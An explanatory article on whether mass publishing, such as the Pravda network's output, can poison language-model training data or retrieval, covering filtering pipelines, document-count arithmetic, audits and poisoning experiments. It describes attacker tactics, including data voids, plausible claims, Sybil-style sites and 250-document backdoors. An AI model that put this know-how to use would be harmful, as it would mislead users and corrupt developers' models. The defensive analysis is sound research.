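# Can flooding the web with text change what AI models answer?

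## How public text reaches a model's answers

A large language model is a program that continues text by estimating which words are likely to follow those so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The training material runs to trillions of words, most of which people put on the public web for their own reasons. Anyone with a website can add to it, and a company, campaign or government can add a great deal. This raises the question of whether a party that publishes far more than everyone else can shift a model's answers towards its own view.

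Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Flooding is a cruder form in which an operator publishes one message a very large number of times, often through many coordinated sites or accounts, hoping the volume will influence the model. Whether this works depends first on what happens to a web page between publication and training.

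### From web page to corpus

A news article can affect training only if a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, finds it. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly release holds roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. A crawler can collect a site's pages quickly if the site has a sitemap, a file that lists them. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so it misses text that pages load through JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl also gives priority to domains that other domains link to.

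Most developers keep secret the next steps in building the corpus, the collection of text on which a model trains. The Allen Institute for AI discloses them, and *Olmo 3* (2025), its paper on the open models of that name, gives counts for nearly every stage.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl releases, up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
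| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty of the 252.6 billion crawled documents made it into training. The odds were better for a distinct page, because many of those documents were repeat crawls of the same pages.

Processing a crawled page starts with text extraction, which removes menus, code, layout and some of the visible text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting short passages in the comment sections of crawled pages, then ran the extraction tool that the Olmo team uses. The tool kept 72% of the planted comments but none of the text in automatically placed advertisements.

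Rule-based filters then remove spam and adult sites on a blocklist, along with pages that are too short, too long, repetitive, or full of symbols or stock spam phrases. The Olmo 3 filters also remove everything that is not in English, which excludes a propaganda site in French or German no matter how many articles it publishes.

Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents, affects flooding most directly. The Olmo team found that 67% of the documents left at that stage were exact copies of others. It then looked for near-copies, such as one article on several domains with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. A thousand identical postings therefore count as one. Copies that differ enough to pass as separate documents, such as translations and thorough rewrites, are still counted separately. Some developers now compare meaning as well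 as wording. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a corpus for small on-device models from which the developers removed any page whose numerical summary of meaning was too similar to another page's. Such a filter might catch paraphrases that the Olmo 3 procedure would miss.

The pages that remain get a quality score from a classifier, a small program trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The Olmo team sorted its pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality. It chose how much of each topic to use by training many tiny models on different mixtures and picking the proportions predicted to give the best test results, which favoured science and software. Then it repeated the best pages. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. This puts repetition back into the corpus, but the amount depends on a page's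 score rather than on how many copies its publisher posted, and none of these steps checks whether the page is true.

Web pages made up 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04%. A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word.

### From Reddit votes to quality scores

Developers once relied more openly on popularity to choose training text. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues built a corpus from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma. Karma is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, so a few votes from strangers could qualify a page, and one person with a handful of accounts could have cast them all. About 45 million links yielded some eight million documents.

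The open corpora of 2025 and 2026 mostly select text with a classifier instead of votes, and some classifiers are much stricter than others. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web corpus, keeps the top 10% of its deduplicated pages by score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removes only about 3% of the English text, though a separate filter has already discarded pages that a small language model predicts too poorly. The MobileLLM-R2 developers choose text by its estimated effect on the skills they want the model to have, rather than by its general quality.

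Reddit users' preferences still shape the corpus indirectly, because one of the sets of good examples behind the Olmo 3 classifier is ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. But someone planning to flood the web now has to write pages that resemble a helpful explanation, rather than collect votes. Several of these classifiers are public, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker would test drafts against them before posting.

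### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through the corpus passage by passage, predicting each next token. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. A claim that appears in many documents leads to many of these small adjustments. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

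Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically show it example conversations to imitate, then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, then reward it for good answers to assigned tasks. These stages use far less text than pretraining, and developers select that text far more carefully. Because they come after pretraining, these stages can strengthen, mask or weaken what the model learned from the web.

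### Three ways in for a flood

This pretraining route is slow. The web text for Olmo 3 ended in December 2024, about a year before the paper appeared. The route is also hard to reverse, because the developer cannot simply delete a document from a finished model. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training shrank the effect of their planted text, so DFRLab's claim that a full and very expensive retrain is the only fix is probably too strong.

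Text can reach a model's answers much faster through retrieval than through training. Many chatbots now search for documents when a user asks a question and use them to write the answer, so a page published in the morning can affect answers that afternoon. The page has to rank well in a search, but it does not have to pass the deduplication and quality filters used on training data. The model itself does not change, and the effect stops if the chatbot's operator blocks the site.

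Users' ratings and conversations are a third route. Developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers, and some train on what users type, so anyone who controls many accounts can supply large amounts of both. Conversations can also influence which web pages a developer accepts. The examples of good text used to train Olmo 3's web page classifier include WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

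News coverage often treats these routes as one. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. In it, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that propaganda was entering the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza covered the same audit in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, but wrote that the propaganda had reached the training data. The two problems need different remedies, and evidence of one does little to establish the other.

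Both pretraining and retrieval are most vulnerable to planted text on topics where little else has been published. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for search queries that return few results or none. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) extended it to search terms for which the available material is limited, non-existent or "deeply problematic". For language models, a data void is a topic on which a few documents make up most of the published text. Two hundred planted articles would be a tiny share of the coverage of a US presidential election, but they might be nearly all the text about a minor official in a small country or a rumour that no newspaper has denied. According to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, when no mainstream outlet has covered a topic, a chatbot using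 retrieval takes its material from the sites that have, some of which exist to spread disinformation.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for truth, is the most discussed example in this debate. The sites publish only copied material, taken from Russian state media such as TASS and RIA Novosti and from pro-Russian Telegram channels. They translate it by machine and post it around the clock under web addresses for particular countries and languages. VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations, exposed the wider operation in February 2024. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

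The network is usually described as having 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes the number of sites to NewsGuard, but that number depends on how sites are counted. The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, found 97 distinct sites across 182 domains and subdomains.

The article figure is less reliable. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which counted the output of ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in January and February 2025 and scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. The result is an annual rate, not a count of what appeared in 2024, and one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The estimate could also be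 too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, published in April 2025 with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 3.7 million articles since mid-2023, excluding some sites aimed at Ukraine. That total suggests that the figure of 3.6 million for 2024 alone is too high. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, reported that the total had passed six million by November 2025. The two counts may not cover the same sites, but the growth between them is consistent with three to four million articles a year during 2025.

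Hardly anyone reads all this. ASP found that the site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and pictures and text overlapped. Because the network published so much for so few readers, ASP inferred in February 2025 that the text was most likely intended for search-engine crawlers and the programs that gather training data. It named the technique "LLM grooming".

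The inference is reasonable but circumstantial, and ASP presented it as one of three motives that could operate together. The others were to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources come across the material, and to make claims feel true by having readers see them in several places. A cheap automated operation that nobody polished would look much the same from outside. ASP also cites timing. It dates the network's creation to February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, but a note in the same document gives early 2022, and ISD gives 2014.

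NewsGuard went further and called the targeting of chatbots confirmed. It cited John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not what the operators of Pravda intend. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes leaked files with plans for Wikipedia-style sites and phony think tanks meant to influence chatbots. Those files come from a different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, so they don't establish the intent of Pravda's operators either.

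The Pravda network's material also spreads through other people's pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The sentences those links support may carry propaganda into a training corpus, even though the links alone do not, and developers trust Wikipedia far more than an unknown news site.

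### Four links to test

The claim that a flood changes a model through its training data holds only if four things are true in sequence.

**The text gets into the corpus.** DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, but pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily enter a model's training corpus. For planted comments, Graf and colleagues multiplied the rates at three stages: 3.4% of crawled pages carried comments, 72% of planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The combined rate is about 0.13%. An operator who owns the site doesn't need a page that carries comments, but the text must still pass the filters.

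**The text changes the model.** Much depends on whether the effect is determined by the number of planted documents (the poison count) or their share of the corpus (the poison rate). Even if all 3.6 million articles entered a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would be about 0.1% of its web documents. That is very little if the rate matters, except on topics almost nobody else has written about, but 3.6 million articles is more than any attacker needs if a fixed number is enough.

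**The change must survive post-training.** A base model that favours a claim may stop favouring it after the developer trains it to be accurate and even-handed. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, post-training removed a larger share of the effect in larger models, though the largest model they tested had only 1.3 billion parameters (weights).

**The effect shows up in the answers users get.** Researchers can detect a shift in the probability a model gives to a sentence even when the shift is too small to change the model's answer to an ordinary question. Questioning the finished chatbot is a more realistic test, but if the chatbot searches the web, a false answer may come from a page it has just retrieved rather than from its training. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time, but this doesn't establish whether the claims came from training or from search.

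## What theory predicts when one side writes more

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in its corpus, whether or not that text is true. It therefore tends to give the answer that appears most often in the corpus, whatever the quality of the sources. This tendency is called source-frequency bias. A short calculation shows where the bias comes from and roughly how many documents an operator would have to add to exploit it.

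### Two answers to one question

Suppose 1,000 documents contain the same sentence except for its last word, which is A in 600 of them and B in the other 400. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A, which leaves 1 − q for B. For each document, training penalises the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. The average penalty, or loss, is

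L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.98 at q = 0.9, mostly because of the 400 documents that end in B, and 0.69 at q = 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.67, when q = 0.6, where the slope of the curve, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. Comparing how much each document adjusts the model gives the same answer. An unexpected word causes a larger adjustment than an expected one, so each A document pushes q up with a strength of 1 − q and each B document pushes q down with a strength of q. At q = 0.6 the two sides cancel, since 600 × 0.4 and 400 × 0.6 are both 240.

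Language models are trained by maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method, in pretraining and in the part of post-training where they imitate example answers. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), this leads their output probabilities to reflect the frequencies in their training data.

What a user sees also depends on how the chatbot picks its words. If it samples according to the probabilities, it answers A 60% of the time, but if it always picks the most likely word, it answers A every time, even though A has only a modest lead in the corpus. Many systems use a setting called the temperature to get a result between these two. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the odds of 60 to 40 become 36 to 16, and A appears 69% of the time.

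The model may also exaggerate one side's lead. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analysed recommender systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and concluded that small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate exposure. They studied which product or video comes next, so their result is only suggestive for factual claims.

### The count to beat

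An operator who wants B to be the likeliest answer needs at least 201 new documents, which would put B ahead by 601 to 600. If the operator wants a chatbot that samples its answers to say B 90% of the time, they need 5,000.

None of these numbers depends on the size of the corpus. The 201 documents would make up about one in 16 million of the web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, and they would have the same effect in a corpus ten times larger, provided the extra text was about other things. The operator needs to outnumber only the documents that give a competing answer on the same topic. In a data void with three documents for A and none for B, four new documents for B are enough, but if there are 100,000 for A, the operator needs more than 100,000.

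The most extreme case is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. If the attacker invents the phrase, only the planted documents show what should follow it. This may be why about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

The four-document figure for a data void is a minimum, and probably too low for many models. A model may fail to learn a claim that appears only a few times in its training data, even when nothing contradicts it. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted paraphrases of four short texts while training a model with about one billion parameters, and adjusted the number of paraphrases until the model gave the facts a target probability. Each text needed about 0.003% of the training data, or about 6.5 million tokens, which is 6,500 pages at 1,000 tokens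 a page. Larger models learn rare facts from less text, so the threshold for a current chatbot could be far lower.

### Document counts and accuracy in real models

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found early evidence that such counts matter outside a worked example. For each question in a trivia collection, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the correct answer. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

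Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. To test cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell substantially on the questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

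The study counted documents that support the correct answer, but not documents that support other answers. It therefore shows that more text helps a model learn a fact, but not that a model gives whichever answer has the most text behind it. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it examines models' wrong answers. Between 40% and 70% of them named something more popular than the right answer. But only 20% to 40% named something that appeared more often than the right answer did with the subject of the question, and this measure is closer to the count in the worked example. So in most errors, the correct answer had at least as much support by this measure as the wrong one.

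Frequent facts can also displace rarer ones that do not contradict them. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) compared an Olmo model's errors with its public training corpus. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the dominant fact's relative popularity, so each tenfold increase in relative popularity added about the same number of percentage points. Simple counting predicts a similar shape, because the dominant fact's share, plotted against the same logarithm, is an S-curve that is nearly straight in the middle. The facts in this study shared only some of their wording, so heavy publication on a well-known subject might distort answers about an obscure one described in similar terms.

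### Training on contradictory documents

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the majority rule directly by training a model on conflicting solutions to mathematical problems and varying the size of the majority. Some of the worked solutions were correct, and the others consistently applied one false rule. Krestnikov compared the probabilities that the model gave to a correct and a false solution of the same problem.

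| Share of solutions using the false rule | Pairs in which the model favoured the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have favoured the false solution in every pair as soon as the false rule had a majority. The model tested, which had only 3.5 million parameters, shifted more gradually but in the same direction. When the two rules were equally common, models of up to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 49% and 51% of the probability that the two solutions shared, so greater size did not give it an advantage.

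Random errors had less influence than a consistent falsehood. When Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and one with a random error, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from counting alone. With four random errors for each correct solution, it put 36% on the correct one, compared with an expected 20%. One consistent false rule of a different design also had less influence than counting would suggest, and Krestnikov leaves the reason open.

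A flood usually repeats one message, so it resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. An operator who publishes several incompatible stories loses more than these percentages suggest. If the operator divides 600 documents equally among three false accounts, each has 200, and 400 truthful documents are enough to make the true account the most likely answer.

Developers also update finished models by continuing pretraining on newer text, so a model may have already learned the true claim before it is trained on a false one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) simulated this in *Layer of Truth* with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text consisted entirely of true and false statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of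 the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Typically a quarter to a third of answers matched neither version, so when half the statements were false, the correct answer was generally still slightly more common than the false one, probably because of the earlier training.

Two of their other findings don't fit simple counting well. The models' preferences often stayed level for a long stretch and then flipped abruptly, and when all the new text was false, a shift was visible after only about 100,000 tokens. Counting gives every document the same weight regardless of when it appears in training, but later text evidently had a much larger effect. Common, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones, although they should have been the hardest to shift if only the number of competing documents mattered.

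### What simple counting leaves out

The calculation applies to the corpus after deduplication and quality selection. An operator therefore needs 201 documents that differ enough not to be removed as duplicates, and more if the developer repeats the competing pages because they score higher on quality.

**Context** matters because the model estimates each word's probability from everything before it, including the language and style of the question. Suppose answer A appears in 590 English documents and ten Serbian ones, while answer B appears in 100 English documents and 300 Serbian ones. A leads by 600 to 400 overall, but B leads by 300 to ten in Serbian. A model that kept its languages separate would answer A in English and B in Serbian. Real models share some knowledge between languages, and Churina and colleagues found that false answers carried over to other languages imperfectly. Style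 should have a similar effect, so a prompt written like a conspiracy forum post should make claims common on such forums more likely.

**Signs of reliability** can also give some documents more influence than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Five texts supported each version of a biography, so neither version had a majority. The model favoured newspaper style over novel style in 64% of comparisons, and correct spelling over bad spelling in 60%. The preference for newspaper style was stronger in larger models.

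Li and colleagues then showed that a model could learn such a preference from scratch. They attributed biographies to invented newspapers and made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other texts about the same people. When each group supplied one text about a new person and the two texts conflicted, the model favoured the group that had agreed with the majority before. The researchers also reversed the preference for newspaper style by making the novels agree with the other texts nine times out of ten.

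Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, isolated the effect by tagging statements with random strings that had no prior meaning. They replaced the names of famous people with aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements linking each alias to a person. Each statement began with one of two tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with separate questions and answers about the alias, and statements with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without questions that could confirm or contradict them. The model learned more from those with the reliable tag. This is implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later documents.

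The effect was small and the data were artificial. In one test, statements with a tag that the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. Still, the effect became stronger in larger models, so it could give established publishers some protection against a flood of text from unknown sites. This would require the text to identify its source, preferably at the start. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model did not distinguish between the two groups of newspapers.

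In both sets of experiments, a source counts as reliable when it agrees with other text in the corpus, and an operator can create that agreement deliberately. Sites that confirm one another might count as more reliable, and so might a site that mixes propaganda with accurate routine news. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data" might poison a model.

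**Consistency with other knowledge** is harder to fake. A false date for a battle conflicts with documents about the general, the treaty and the next battle, and an operator would have to outnumber or rewrite those too. Krestnikov imitated this by adding checks that tied the answers to other tasks. In the smallest model, the correct solution then beat the consistent false one in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. In the model with 86 million parameters, the share rose from 51% to about 61%. These comparisons use a cruder measure than his main results.

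Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found the same limit in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. For each false claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents asserting it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Plausible claims, such as that a golfer refused to join a rival tour in 2022, mostly held up when another model argued against them. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were fragile. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text asserting it. An operator would therefore do best with plausible claims about subjects that have few connections to anything else, such as many recent events and minor public figures.

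### Averages, medians and false identities

Statisticians have long used the median, the middle value, to limit the influence of a minority of false reports. If nine thermometers read 20 degrees and a tenth reads 1,000, the average is 118 but the median is still 20. One bad reading can move the average to any value, but the median stays within the range of the accurate readings as long as they are more than half of the total.

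In the worked example, if each A document counts as 0 and each B document as 1, the average is 0.4, which is the probability the model gives to B. Every added B document raises the average, but the median stays at 0 as long as A has more documents. With two possible answers, a chatbot that samples its answers behaves like the average, and one that always gives the most likely answer behaves like the median. A small flood of B documents therefore makes the sampling chatbot answer B somewhat more often, but the other chatbot keeps answering A until B documents are the majority, and then it always answers B.

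A developer could apply the same remedy to publishers, taking the majority view across websites so that a site with three million articles counts no more than a site with ten. But this works only if different websites belong to different people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described the problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share storage and other tasks. A network may keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it. If one party operates all those machines under separate identities, the extra copies give no protection. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

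Douceur's paper proves that the obvious defences fail without a trusted authority to certify identities. If the network makes each identity do resource-intensive work, a party with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest member can maintain 100 identities. Unless the network tests all identities at once, that party can reuse its resources to pass the test for one identity after another, without limit. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because enough false members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that the conditions for resisting the attack, including nearly equal resources for everyone, are unrealistic in a large system.

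The web is far from meeting those conditions. Domains are cheap, a crawler visits them at different times, and sites under common control can link to one another. The 97 sites that the American Sunlight Project attributed to the Pravda network would count as 97 separate publishers. A developer can act as the missing authority by keeping its own list of known publishers or by tracing common ownership, but the result then depends on both the developer's judgement about sources and the number of documents.

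### What theory cannot settle

A change in a model's direct answer may have little effect on what the model does with the information. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, using a dose of 1,000 documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. In a game where the same facts determined which card to choose, they picked the card matching the false version only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true documents. For some facts, the models still answered correctly, but their choices shifted towards the false version. A calculation based on document counts predicts neither result.

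It is also uncertain whether models learn a general sense of what is true or only of what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this at successive points in training by showing a model examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asking it to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between judging by what was true and judging by what sounded true, with no steady improvement. A model might therefore be more likely to accept a plausible falsehood at one stage of training than at another.

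The calculation also doesn't cover post-training, which can change the answer without changing the count. It requires the number of distinct documents on each side of a given question that have reached a real corpus, which cannot be derived from theory.

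## What audits of training data have found

The leading developers keep their training data secret, so researchers search Common Crawl, study the datasets that open projects release, or test whether a model can reproduce a particular text.

### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. The entire archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site grew faster, so the crawler collected only part of what the network published. DFRLab suspects the crawler had begun to assign the domain a higher value.

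Common Crawl reports that its June 2026 release held 2.10 billion pages. Even if all 40,000 articles had been in a single release of that size, they would have made up only about one page in 50,000.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone doesn't justify that confidence, because the effect should depend on how many other documents address the same claims, which DFRLab did not measure.

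### What a completion test shows

DFRLab used a completion test to find out whether propaganda had passed from the archive into a model. The researchers gave a base model the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. A model that was not trained on the article will usually write something plausible in different words, so a long exact match is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. The test needs a base model because post-training teaches a model to reply to a text rather than continue it.

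DFRLab chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few very large base models that the public can use. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test says nothing about Pravda. DFRLab tried older material instead:

- **An RT article.** In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article repeating a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word.
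- **A Chinese press release.** The model also came close to reproducing a press release for a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War. It had appeared on sites belonging to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms.
- **Reliable Russian News.** This site belongs to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 archived pages from it, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content.

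A successful completion shows that the model trained on the text, but not where the text came from. Other sites may have copied the RT article, or quoted it at length to rebut it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from an open corpus every website that blocks AI crawlers. The share of documents containing a 50-word passage from the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

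A failed completion is harder to interpret. Meta filters and deduplicates its training data, so it may have discarded the Doppelgänger pages. But the model could also have trained on each page once and learned some of the claims without the wording, because models mostly memorise text that they see many times. Even a successful completion doesn't show that the model would repeat the biolabs claim when a user asks about it.

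### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for comment sections, and their planted texts averaged about 38 words.

In other researchers' experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. At the combined success rate of about 0.13%, getting that many into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

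| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | – | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts would end at a page with no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. But the estimate also assumes the attacker can post on every page that has comments. In a separate count by the same researchers, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages to try would rise to more than 800,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider feasible for automated software.

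The true odds are probably lower, because the researchers did not post anything on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would delete some comments before a crawler arrived. The deduplication tool in the simulation removed none of the planted text, but it compared whole documents, and a comment is only a small part of a page. The Olmo 3 developers also cut repeated passages, which might remove a comment pasted word for word on thousands of pages. Other developers' filters could be stricter or looser.

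Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, a planted claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%. Rewriting would therefore remove some crude attacks but leave much ordinary propaganda.

### The 2023 estimate for Wikipedia

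Earlier work on poisoning focused on sources that developers were known to use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied Wikipedia, which discourages crawlers and instead publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when the software copies it. A false edit can therefore stay in a training corpus for years after volunteers remove it from Wikipedia.

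Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records to estimate that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The smaller editions were often more exposed because their snapshot times were easier to predict.

The researchers did not edit Wikipedia themselves. They considered such high rates unlikely in practice, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. They warned the Wikimedia Foundation and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review. In the same paper, they looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned two large image collections by buying expired web domains, and found none.

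Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus, according to Graf and colleagues, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.004% of the total. That share is negligible if the effect depends on the proportion of poisoned documents, but it amounts to far more than 250 documents.

### State media in large and small languages

Governments don't need to plant comments, because their news outlets already publish in bulk and rarely charge readers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, an open English corpus built from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. These articles had already passed the filters of a real training corpus, which makes them better evidence of what models are trained on than unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

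"State media" here includes both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. The last column below is the first column multiplied by the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
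| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The shares are high mostly because there is so little other text. FineWeb-2 has only about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, and about 30,000 of them come from state media. The 40,000 Pravda articles would be one page in 50,000 of an English crawl, but if someone translated them into Uyghur and they passed the filters, they would make up almost a fifth of the Uyghur pages.

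The table does not show which government is responsible. Some Uyghur pages come from unlabeled outlets, and the controlled group includes the US Agency for Global Media, whose Radio Free Asia has long published in Uyghur.

State media made up only 0.2–0.6% of English pages in each crawl. The share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because pages from independent state media became rarer. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01% of all English pages, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19%.

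Li and colleagues found two abrupt shifts behind the trend. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Part of the trend depends on the labels. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, although the US Agency for Global Media had been labeled independent until that year. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

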